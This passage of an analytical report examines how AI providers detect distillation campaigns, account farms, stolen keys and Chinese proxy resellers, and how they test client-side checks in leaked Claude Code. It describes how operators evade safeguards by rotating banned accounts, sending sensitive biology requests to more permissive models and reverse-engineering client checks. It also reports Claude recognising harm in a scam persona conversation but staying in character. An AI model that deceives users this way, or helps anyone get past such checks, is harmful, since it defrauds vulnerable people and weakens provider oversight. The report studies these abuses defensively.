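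| Infrastructure | Anthropic traced one relay to proxies that a banned account farm had also used | Residential proxies | Server-side |
| Tips from other companies | Partners told Anthropic that they had seen the same actors | Operators spread requests over several providers and clouds | Presumably the partners' own server records |

The entry for metadata is the least certain because Anthropic does not say which details it used. A network address would be server-side evidence, but a user name that an operator's software put in a header would come from the client. The operator could remove the name, so it would help only while the operator was careless. It may still be excellent evidence when it appears, since few outsiders would think to plant a senior engineer's details in thousands of requests.

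None of the companies credits a CAPTCHA, a browser fingerprint or an attestation with exposing a campaign. This is weaker evidence for server-side analytics than it seems, because a client-side check that stops someone from opening an account leaves no campaign to report, and providers may keep quiet about checks that adversaries could study. The reports do show that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts passed whatever checks there were at sign-up, and that providers later found them in their own records.

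Some evidence came from operators who used the same model for their own engineering. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request to Claude for help with a grant application about experiments that might make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform hid its users' content by sending it through a service with zero data retention. But its developers wrote their software with Claude through ordinary reseller accounts, so Anthropic could read how the platform worked and whom it served. Anthropic would have had much less evidence if the developers had used another company's model for programming.

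In that case, a filter that checked one request at a time provided the first lead, but finding the rest required account and network records. The two methods complement each other when the operator sends at least one plainly forbidden request, which distillers seldom need to do.

### Requests per account and the limits of rate limits

Several disclosures give enough detail to calculate how hard the operators worked each account:

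requests per account per day = total requests / (accounts × days)

For the Moonshot relay this is 300,000 / (5,380 × 10), or about 6.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spike at OpenAI, July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 | about 2 |
| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
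| Zhipu's reasoning pipeline | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba's peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |

Even the busiest of these accounts were far below a normal rate limit. Anthropic's lowest standard limit, 1,000 requests a minute, allows 1.44 million a day. An average Alibaba account would have used less than a minute's worth of that allowance, and three accounts running continuously at that limit could have sent all the peak traffic.

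A much lower limit on requests per account would have helped little. If the provider had allowed each account 100 requests a day, the first three campaigns in the table could have continued as before, and Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. At $6 an account, the invented price in the earlier cost model, the extra 26,500 accounts would cost about $160,000, which a large company could probably afford. An honest customer with a batch of 100,000 documents would have to wait 1,000 days for the results. To slow Moonshot's relay, the limit would have to be under six requests a day, which many people who use a chatbot at work would reach in a morning.

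Limits on spending and tokens can take effect sooner than limits on requests. If each exchange cost 5 cents (another invented figure), an account that sent 860 a day would reach the $500 monthly cap of Anthropic's lowest tier in about 12 days. This may be one reason why Alibaba needed so many accounts. Another is that a provider can ban accounts, and a campaign with 3,500 of them loses little when one is banned. The cap would not matter to the Moonshot relay, whose average account would have spent less than $3 in ten days.

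These are averages, and the accounts were probably not equally busy. A pool may include many idle accounts in reserve and a few that send most of the requests, and a limit would affect those few. The OpenAI figure counts only requests that fitted the extraction pattern, so those users may also have sent other requests. The Zhipu figure assumes that all the exchanges in its pipeline went through the 273 accounts.

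The accounts were detectable despite their low volume. Users sent an average of four matching requests each over the two days of the July spike. Four requests for step-by-step reasoning would be almost no evidence of misuse, but hardly any honest customer asks a model to transcribe its encrypted reasoning, so four requests of that kind are strong evidence. The provider has to know what to look for, which was difficult in July because the method was new, according to OpenAI.

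The Moonshot relay was harder to detect by volume because its accounts sent ordinary people's questions at about the rate of an ordinary person. The accounts in Khilar's simulated campaigns sent about 33 prompts a week, or 5 a day, so the volume in that study was realistic. Anthropic has not said which signal first alerted it to the relay. It says in general terms that it uses metadata and irregular activity to identify accounts in proxy networks, then tries to attribute the whole group to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

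### Stolen keys

A stolen key avoids much of this analysis because the account belongs to a real customer with a payment history. The criminal group that attacked other organisations with one stolen Claude key kept using it for about three weeks. Linking accounts would not have helped, since there was only one. The provider would have had to notice a change in the customer's behaviour, perhaps in what it asked for or where it connected from. The customer can also notice the bill, as the startup in IBM's example presumably did. A thief can avoid this by keeping the account's spending near its usual level, which may still allow heavy use if the customer is large.

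Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, took a similar case to court in December 2024, against a group it later named Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to reach Azure's AI services and sold that access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The group's software sent requests designed to resemble those of legitimate Azure customers. With a valid key, such requests would pass a check limited to credentials and request format.

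Distillers also use stolen keys. Anthropic says that proxy services often rent out pools that mix stolen credentials with accounts opened under false identities. A provider that bans a whole pool may therefore cut off some customers whose keys were stolen. Canceling the stolen keys and issuing new ones would be better, but the provider must first distinguish those customers' accounts from the fraudulent ones.

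### A dating-app network that looked like role-play

Anthropic's dating-app case shows that a provider may learn little from reading the text. A China-based studio had built more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for the personas, roughly 94 for each person. Users paid for more messages with in-app coins.

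The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, which Anthropic allows its customers to build. Neither the charges nor the claim that users were talking to people appeared in any exchange. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character and answered. A classifier that processed each conversation separately would have had to distinguish these personas from legitimate fictional companions without seeing the advertising, which was where they differed.

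The studio had also prepared for scrutiny by users and app stores. It mixed real people into the feed, about one for every three AI personas, and had them make the video calls and follow users on social media. Part of the apps' interface appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing them. The studio also varied the names in the code from app to app to defeat the similarity checks app stores use to find related products. A reviewer who relied on what an app displayed, or on comparing its code with known apps, could easily have approved it.

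Anthropic does not say what first exposed the network. Most of the accounts came from proxy networks, and Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts through general enforcement against account abuse. A provider can therefore shut down a fraud because of how its operators obtained access, without having understood the fraud. So a scammer who opened one account honestly and paid the bills would be harder to catch than one who used a reseller.

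### Reactions to bans

Operators generally responded to bans by switching to other accounts. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, replacements for banned accounts appeared within hours, according to Just Security. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so it could lose hundreds without much effect. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that rival laboratories were renting accounts from the same services.

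The platform for life-science researchers also recovered, but more slowly. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that did not retain data. The developers also changed the software to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic saw fewer forbidden requests, but the researchers could still get answers elsewhere.

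Zhipu made a similar choice after giving up an attempt to distil the cyber-security skills of Claude Fable, a newer model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Neither operator had to get better at imitating honest users, because an easier target was available. Switching targets is probably the form of adaptation that takes the least effort while providers differ in how well they defend themselves.

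### The joint advisory of September 2026

In an advisory published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also described systems that switch automatically to another provider or route when one blocks them, and tests that check whether a provider has tampered with its answers.

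Their advice to providers consists of three immediate actions: detect anomalous accounts and prompts, subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, and share information with other companies. All the signals they recommend are server-side. Help Net Security lists the main ones in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026):

- use around the clock, without the idle periods of a person
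- unusual ratios between subscriptions and API use
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost at once
- coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts
- sudden changes in identifying metadata

Several of these signals make sense mainly for subscriptions meant for one person. The agencies allege that Chinese companies bought premium chat subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Round-the-clock use is suspicious on such a subscription, but an API account with the same pattern may belong to a bank. A firm that has tested its software elsewhere might also use a new API account at full volume from the first day. As eSecurity Planet points out in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), heavy business use can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone cannot establish misuse.

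Of the five signals in the list, only coordination and changes in metadata seem likely to expose an account that sends two or six requests a day, as in the table of requests per account. Such an account is not at its maximum, does not work at enterprise scale and may well be idle at night. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also mention similar registration and payment details across accounts, which would be more useful for detecting low-volume accounts.

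Following the advice to alter responses makes false positives harder to find. The agencies want providers to do it without telling suspects, who could otherwise change accounts. They say providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, though a provider would first have to recognise them. Customers banned by mistake usually complain, which is one of the few ways providers learn about false positives, but customers who silently receive worse answers may never find out. SecureWorld adds that honest heavy users now have reason to wonder whether this is happening to them.

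Of the agencies' advice, information sharing is best suited to these campaigns, because an operator that splits its traffic evenly across five services gives each of them only a fifth of the evidence. But the agencies do not name a body to organise the exchange and, as SecureWorld notes, do not say what legal protection participants would have.

### Disputes over attribution

Outsiders can check only some of the claims in these reports. For the dating apps, Anthropic published web domains, a network address, the names of the apps and two identifiers of their software, so another investigator could look for the same infrastructure. It published nothing comparable for the laboratories. It said that metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but released neither the metadata nor the names. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot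 but said it was unclear whether all the operators belonged to one actor. CyberScoop found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and the company declined to share more "for security reasons". That reason is plausible, since operators could use the details to avoid detection, but without them outsiders cannot check the attribution.

Shared proxies make attribution even harder. If one pool of accounts carried requests for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, knowing that an account belongs to the pool does not show which company was responsible for a given request. Investigators have to work that out from the request's content or metadata, which careful operators strip of identifying details.

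Some details in the US government's advisory are inconsistent. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The original R1 cannot have been trained on its outputs, though later versions of V3 could have been. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so using it required no fraudulent account. These look like drafting errors rather than signs that the campaigns did not happen, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

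The agencies and Anthropic also name different laboratories. The agencies accuse StepFun of distilling four Claude models, but Anthropic did not name StepFun in February or September. Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the six laboratories the agencies accuse. The agencies and Anthropic may have had different evidence or standards of proof. If the accusation against StepFun is correct, Anthropic, which has published the most detailed reports of any provider, either missed a campaign against its own models or chose not to disclose it. Neither list can be used to estimate how many campaigns went undetected.

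All of the accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic competes with the companies it names and supports export controls on advanced chips, and it argued in its February disclosure that the campaigns strengthen the case for those controls. OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, Computer Weekly reports. The government had taken a position before the advisory. In an April memo that ASIS International quotes, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The advisory repeats that accusation, but Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus and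 not Fable.

The accusations may be true even though the accusers have an interest in making them, and some of the claims support one another. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that Moonshot tried to recover hidden reasoning by moving it between conversations, and independent researchers confirmed that attacks of this kind worked. But the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data, so their advisory is not clearly independent corroboration. The agencies' claim that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns has the least support. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer it as an inference and present no direct evidence of state direction.

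According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not accuse Moonshot of copying OpenAI's models at that point and said it was "too early" to judge. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it was published, saying that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

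The ministry's second point is true, and the providers agree with it. They object to fraudulent accounts, breach of terms and concealment. Critics nevertheless see a double standard. Asia Times cites the American company Thinking Machines Lab, which said in July that it had begun the later training of its Inkling model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi's weights are free to download, so the company did not need to deceive anybody to get the data. A provider's server-side records can provide evidence of deception, such as false identities and stolen cards, but they cannot settle whether training on another model's answers is wrong when nobody was deceived.

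## Client-side checks found in AI products

Providers build client-side checks into their own software, though none has credited such a check with exposing a distillation campaign. Outsiders know most about the checks in Claude Code, because Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code. Version 2.1.88, released on 30 March 2026, included a file that let people recover readable source code from the compressed program. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an intern at a blockchain company noticed the file and posted more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made over 40,000 copies. Anthropic blamed human error and said no customer data had leaked.

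The leak covered only the program that runs on customers' machines. The code on Anthropic's servers, which receive the results of the checks, remained private, so most claims about what the servers do are inferences.

### A marker for the official program

*Claude Code's Defense in Depth*, an analysis of the leaked code, describes the main check as follows:

1. Claude Code writes a short row of zeros into the request.
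2. Just before the request leaves the machine, a lower layer of the program replaces the zeros with a computed value.
3. The server verifies the value to confirm that the request came from a real copy of Claude Code.

The leaked code contains only the first step. A programmer's comment beside it describes the other two. The code that computes the value is in Anthropic's private version of Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, and did not leak. The leaked code also doesn't show what the server does with a request that has a wrong value. The server might reject the request, count it against the account or just log it.

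This is weaker attestation than Apple's App Attest because, as far as the code shows, ordinary software computes the marker without a protected chip.

Claude Code attaches a second value, a three-character fingerprint calculated from the version number, a fixed secret and a few characters of the user's first message. The server can repeat the calculation, and a mismatch suggests that the message was changed in transit. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* infers that Anthropic looks for API keys with unusually many mismatches rather than judging single requests. This approach would make sense because three characters allow only 4,096 values and an honest company's own software might alter some messages. But the client code cannot show whether Anthropic runs such an analysis.

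The program also looks for signs that a response came through one of seven known gateways, intermediary services that manage calls to AI models, and records the result in its usage logs. *Claude Code's Defense in Depth* interprets this as intelligence-gathering about distillers. The check may instead be for troubleshooting, since many ordinary companies use gateways and engineers need to know about them when something breaks. The code does not block the gateways it detects.

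### Decoy tools and signed reasoning

A coding agent works by calling tools, such as one that reads a file, and each request includes definitions of the available tools. When a certain flag is on, Claude Code asks the server to add definitions of tools that do not exist. Anyone who recorded the traffic to train a model would also capture these decoys, and the model might then try to call the fake tools.

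The leaked code contains the request for decoys but not the decoys themselves. The feature is off by default and Anthropic can switch it on remotely, so the code is not evidence that any customer received a decoy. Decoys are meant to make copied answers less valuable, like the altered responses that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend for suspected distillers, and do not detect who is copying. The feature does not depend on suspicion of a particular account, so honest users could receive decoys too.

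Trend Micro, a security company, lists cryptographic signatures alongside the decoys as protection against competitors who train on Claude's traffic. Each signature accompanies a passage of Claude's reasoning. According to a comment in the code, the signature is tied to the API key used to generate the passage, and the API rejects the passage if it is sent back under a different key. This limits reuse of the reasoning in later requests, but it does not hide the text or prevent copying. The signatures are better understood as a server-side protection, because the client carries them but cannot determine whether they are valid.

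### A marker hidden in the date

Three months later, developers found another check by examining the installed program, without the help of a leak. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) reproduces the relevant code from version 2.1.196. The check ran only when a user had set Claude Code to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's. It compared that address with a concealed list of Chinese companies, AI laboratories and resellers, and read the computer's time zone.

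Claude Code then recorded the results in the sentence that tells the model today's date, using one of four nearly identical apostrophes and one of two date separators. The eight combinations encoded three yes-or-no answers: whether the address was on the list, whether it contained a Chinese laboratory's name, and whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone.

Thereallo thought that Anthropic "probably" read the marker on its servers. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes a reply from Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic. Shihipar said the feature was an experiment launched in March to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation. He said the team had since introduced "stronger mitigations" and would remove the marker in the next day's release. His reply confirms the marker's purpose, but not how the servers used it or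 how many resellers it caught.

Client-side checks are normally weak because the suspect controls the machine they run on. Here the suspect was the reseller, but the program ran on the machines of the reseller's customers, so the idea had some merit. A marker inside the prompt would also stay with the customer's text when a relay forwarded it. DeepSeek, which Anthropic accuses of forwarding its own customers' Claude Code requests to Claude, would have been an obvious target. Still, Thereallo judged that any serious adversary could easily defeat the marker.

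Honest users could also trigger the marker. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* notes that people use custom addresses for corporate gateways and local proxies as well as for resellers. Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have sent the same information in a documented field. That would have warned resellers, but the marker stayed secret for only about three months anyway. According to The Decoder, the Reddit user who first exposed the marker dated it to a version released on 2 April and called it a fundamental violation of trust. Such complaints have some force because the program can read a developer's files and run commands.

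### Why subscriptions give providers more reason to check

API customers pay for every token, so the provider earns the same amount whichever program sends the request. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, which was between $20 and $200 a month for individual Claude plans in early 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that one copy of OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets AI agents run continuously, can use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of model access a day at API prices. At that rate, it would use up the value of a $200 monthly fee in one to five hours.

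Those are list prices rather than Anthropic's costs, and subscriptions have usage limits, so the real loss on an account would be smaller. Limits do not remove the problem, though, because a flat price is affordable when most customers use much less than their allowance. People stop to eat and sleep, but an agent can use the full allowance every day. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* accordingly says that the advertised limits on individual plans assume "ordinary, individual usage".

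A provider could lower everyone's allowance, which would hurt users who only occasionally have a busy day. It could instead forbid outside programs or charge for them separately, which requires a way to tell which program is calling. A marker for the official program is useful for this even if it doesn't help detect fraud.

### The dispute over third-party coding tools

OpenCode, an open-source alternative to Claude Code, let people log in with their Claude subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, it sent headers that made its requests appear to come from Anthropic's own program. On 9 January 2026 Anthropic began refusing such requests from OpenCode and similar tools. Shihipar said that the company had tightened its safeguards against imitation of Claude Code. It is unclear how Anthropic's servers distinguished these tools from Claude Code. The marker in the leaked code was designed to do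 this, but the code dates from March and does not show what Anthropic was using in January.

The new safeguards also caused false positives. Shihipar acknowledged that abuse filters had automatically banned some users by mistake, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic lifted all the bans it knew about. Anthropic may have correctly identified these customers as users of an unofficial program, but that did not make them abusers who deserved bans.

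*Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's history of the dispute, reports that Anthropic wrote the restriction explicitly into its consumer terms in mid-February, about six weeks after enforcement began. In March, Anthropic sent legal demands to OpenCode, which removed its Claude login. On 4 April, Anthropic announced that subscriptions no longer covered third-party tools and offered subscribers a one-time credit of $100 or $200.

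Anthropic's main argument was about capacity. In Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Axios adds that heavy use by agents can leave less capacity for everyone else. Shihipar also gave a technical reason, which was that outside tools introduced bugs that Anthropic could not diagnose and that users blamed on the model. Developers could still use all of these tools with an API key, at API prices.

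The developers objected most strongly to how Anthropic carried out the January block, which came without warning, broke software that people relied on for work, and left small teams and volunteers to repair their tools. Some also rejected the principle behind it. Kilo's *The Subsidy Was Never About You* quotes Jeremy Howard's complaint that Anthropic had redefined "interactive" use to mean use of its own front end. Kilo makes a competing tool and so has an interest in the matter, but the complaint is fair. Anthropic offered a plugin that made Claude Code work in long automatic loops, so it evidently did not object to automation as such. According to the developer's history, the difference was that Anthropic controlled the rate limits and collected usage data in its own program.

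Much of the disagreement is about what a subscriber has bought. If it is a quantity of computing, the server can count tokens and the customer can use any program. If it is a particular product at a price that depends on how people use it, the provider has a reason to check the program. OpenAI took the more permissive view and worked with OpenCode so that ChatGPT subscribers could use their plans there, which made a selling point of something that breached the other company's terms.

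In May, Anthropic planned to support outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that the credit would be $20, $100 or $200, depending on the subscription, with further use charged at API rates. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due to start. It explained then, in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, that third-party apps would continue to draw on ordinary subscription limits.

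Anthropic's rules still restrict which programs can offer a Claude subscription login. Developers may not build one into their own apps, but they may host an unmodified copy of Claude Code and let customers sign in to it. A working attestation would be a natural way to check that the copy is unmodified. In November Anthropic also banned reselling subscriptions through proxies, according to the Russian report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). A marker for genuine software could not enforce that ban alone, because the ban concerns how people use their accounts.

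### ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI has a similar financial reason to run checks on the ChatGPT website, which some visitors use for free. MyNameIsNickT, a Hacker News poster who claimed to work on OpenAI's integrity team, said the site checks for bots, scraping and fraud so that its limited processors serve real users. The poster said the team monitors delays and false positives but gave no figures. Another commenter noted that the account was brand new, so the posts are weaker evidence than a statement on OpenAI's own site.

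The discussion began with a claim that ChatGPT stops visitors from typing until a check by Cloudflare has finished. One commenter doubted that anybody had demonstrated this. Another, who claimed to have developed the first version of Google's equivalent system, gave a reason for such a delay. If people could type before the script had loaded, a missing report from it might only mean a slow connection. Making every visitor wait for the script rules out that explanation, so a missing report becomes a sign of automation, but the wait also makes the page slower for genuine visitors.

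The same commenter said that Google's bot detection in general, not Gemini's in particular, continually computes a new key from the browser's environment instead of keeping a fixed one in the program. According to the developer's history of the Claude dispute, Google restricted the accounts of some Gemini subscribers in February 2026 because they had used their logins through OpenClaw. Google could evidently recognise that traffic, but the restrictions do not show whether it used a client-side check or its server records. Even less is public about checks in the companies' phone apps.

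### What exposure did to each check

Some of the Claude Code checks depended on secrecy more than others. The judgements in the last column of this table are estimates, because Anthropic has not published detection rates for any of the checks.

| Check | What it relied on | How Anthropic can change it | Likely value after exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marker for the official program | Code that did not leak | New release of Claude Code | Reduced, but still useful alongside other evidence |
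| Message fingerprint | A fixed secret, which leaked | New release, coordinated with cloud partners | Low against informed adversaries |
| Decoy tools | Copiers not noticing the decoys | On the server | Reduced, because copiers know to look for them |
| Signed reasoning | Verification on the server | On the server | Largely unchanged |
| Gateway reports | Users not knowing about them | New release | Mainly information about ordinary users |
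| Date marker | Secrecy | Anthropic promised to remove it | None once removed |

The leak caused the most trouble for the message fingerprint, because the leaked code contained its secret and a comment warning programmers not to change the method without coordinating with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic can replace the marker for the official program more freely, but the server has to accept the old marker until customers on older versions update, or it will lock them out. Features with a remote switch are easier to manage, since Anthropic can turn them on or off without a new release.

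*Claude Code's Defense in Depth* describes a general design in which the client tags requests and the server makes the decisions. This limits the damage from a leak, because Anthropic can change how much weight the server gives to a tag without telling anyone. Suppose an account sends requests labelled as coming from Claude Code but without a valid marker. The user could be a hobbyist with an unofficial tool, and after the mistaken bans in January, the missing marker alone would be a poor reason to close the account. If the account also shares a payment card with 300 others that send similar prompts, the missing marker adds a little to an already strong case.

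## Studies of the market in accounts, phone numbers and proxies

Operators have to replace banned accounts, so the price of a new account determines how much a ban or a sign-up check costs them. Hardly anyone has directly measured the price of accounts with AI providers. The best evidence comes from studies of Chinese proxy resellers, which need a constant supply of accounts, and of the older markets in phone numbers and internet addresses that serve these resellers.

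### Who supplies a transfer station

Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, gives the fullest description of these resellers, or transfer stations. A customer points a program such as Claude Code at the station's server and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and so needs neither a foreign bank card nor software to disguise their location. Several kinds of business make this possible:

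| Participant | What they supply |
| --- | --- |
| Account merchants | Accounts that they register or acquire in bulk |
| Text-message platforms | Foreign phone numbers for sign-up codes |
| Card merchants and proxy networks | Ways to pay and connect as if from abroad |
| Reverse engineers | Analysis of Anthropic's client programs, including changes to their checks |
| Transfer stations | The server, the billing and the rotation of accounts |
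| Secondary resellers | Retail access, for example on the shopping site Taobao |

Most participants handle only one or two of these jobs and never deal with the rest of the chain. When Anthropic bans a station's accounts, the merchants who supplied them stay in business, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

Starting a station also seems to take little skill. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services through the code that academic researchers had published with their papers. Eleven ran on freely available software for pooling and reselling model access, mainly OneAPI and its derivative. Fifteen belonged to anonymous individuals, and four had closed by the time the study was written up.

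The reverse engineers' work spreads in much the same way. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chat sites and coding tools into an API. Of the projects' 1,588 separate routes to a model, 83.2% contacted the provider's servers directly instead of going through a browser or the official program. About a fifth of all the routes could choose or rotate between accounts. Ninety projects shared parts of their code history, which is consistent with many people reusing one person's work on imitating a client. The study left out routes that relied only on paid subscriptions, so its projects overlap only partly with the transfer stations.

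Nobody knows how large the market is. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude, but the count comes from one occupant, and the district is full of technology companies. Qian also relied on informal evidence: conversations with people in the market, public discussions among developers and desk research. She did not survey the stations or buy from a sample of them, so her description of how the trade is organised is more reliable than any estimate of how common each practice is.

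### How resellers undercut the official price

Qian found that stations usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1, and puts the typical discount at 70–90%. At an assumed exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, the 1-yuan price is a discount of 86%. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 stations for the security vendor Vectoral and found median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Claude credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard gives the rate as 13 cents on the dollar, but the price was 0.13 yuan per dollar of credit, or a little under 2 US cents.

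According to Qian, stations get cheap access by registering accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit, buying other people's unused allowances, exploiting corporate and educational discounts, or dividing one $200-a-month subscription among several customers. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the station almost nothing. Qian could not establish how much of the supply is stolen, which matters because a higher sign-up price does little to deter someone who pays with another person's card.

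Some stations also save money by delivering less than they sell. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in their study in depth (Qian's article says they audited all 17). Of the 24 model connections they checked, 11 failed a test that compares the answers with those typical of the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the three services.

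Cheaper services may be worse in this respect. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 resellers' answers with those from the official APIs. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so the evidence is only suggestive. Altered instructions or settings could also explain some of the differences. The study covered only services with English-language sites that took credit cards or PayPal, which probably excluded most of those that cater to Chinese customers.

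Five of the 20 services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five, and found that the customer had been charged for the extra tokens. Customers can therefore save less than the advertised discount per token implies. The provider can also lose less than the discount implies, because requests that a service secretly sends to another company's cheaper model never reach the provider.

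The last source of income is the sale of logs. Every prompt and answer passes through the station's server, and several Chinese developers claim that stations make their money mainly by selling this text to people who train models. Qian treats the claim as unverified. Customers cannot check it either because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a reseller can store a conversation and still return a good answer. Anthropic's accusation that SenseTime bought such transcripts gives the claim some support. If log sales are common, a station could sell access at a loss, and might absorb a rise in the price of accounts without charging its customers more.

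### Phone numbers

Phone verification is meant to work because one person can't easily obtain many numbers. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer asks for a number when someone opens an account, but still asks for one before issuing a customer's first API key. Sellers with racks of SIM cards will receive the confirmation code for buyers for a fee.

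University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index that tracks these fees on more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors and take prices from four of the largest at any one time. An analysis of a year's data, published in *Science* in December 2025, found large differences between countries:

| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification, July 2024 to July 2025 |
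| --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

These are averages across many kinds of platform, so the price for an AI provider may differ. The Jerusalem Post quotes study co-author Jon Roozenbeek calling the costs "absolutely trivial".

The listed price of a phone number doesn't account for failed verifications. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card is much harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's. If both vendors charged the American average and gave no refunds, a successful verification would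 cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second.

Those figures help explain the resellers' discounts. Someone who spends $1.24 to collect $5 of free credit gets model access at 75% below the official price, and at 29 cents the saving is 94%. This calculation leaves out labour, internet connections and accounts that the provider bans before they have used the credit. But if phone verification is the main obstacle, free credits alone could support the prices that Qian and Lenhard report.

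The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. They argue that similar rules elsewhere would discourage abuse. But an operator can buy numbers from the cheapest country that a model provider accepts. A number's country matters more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the number. In the month before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, apparently because people running influence campaigns needed local numbers. The researchers found no such link to elections on Facebook, where an account registered in one country can easily reach people in another. An API account is more like a Facebook account, because only the provider sees the number.

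A provider could refuse numbers from the cheapest countries, but it would turn away honest customers there, and British numbers cost only 10 cents. Sending the code through WhatsApp, which OpenAI offers for some codes, might be more useful. A WhatsApp verification costs $1.02 on average, so an account farmer who needed a number with a working WhatsApp account might pay more, though nobody has published a measurement of this.

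Legal intervention has had a limited effect so far. After Russia banned registration by third parties, vendors stopped selling Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling other countries' numbers. Britain outlawed SIM farms in April 2025, and the index could eventually show whether prices there rise. In an older experiment, the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, bought more than 54,000 fake interactions on social media with little or no resistance. It found that platforms had become better at blocking fake accounts, but saw no sign that large-scale manipulation was becoming substantially more expensive.

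### Internet connections

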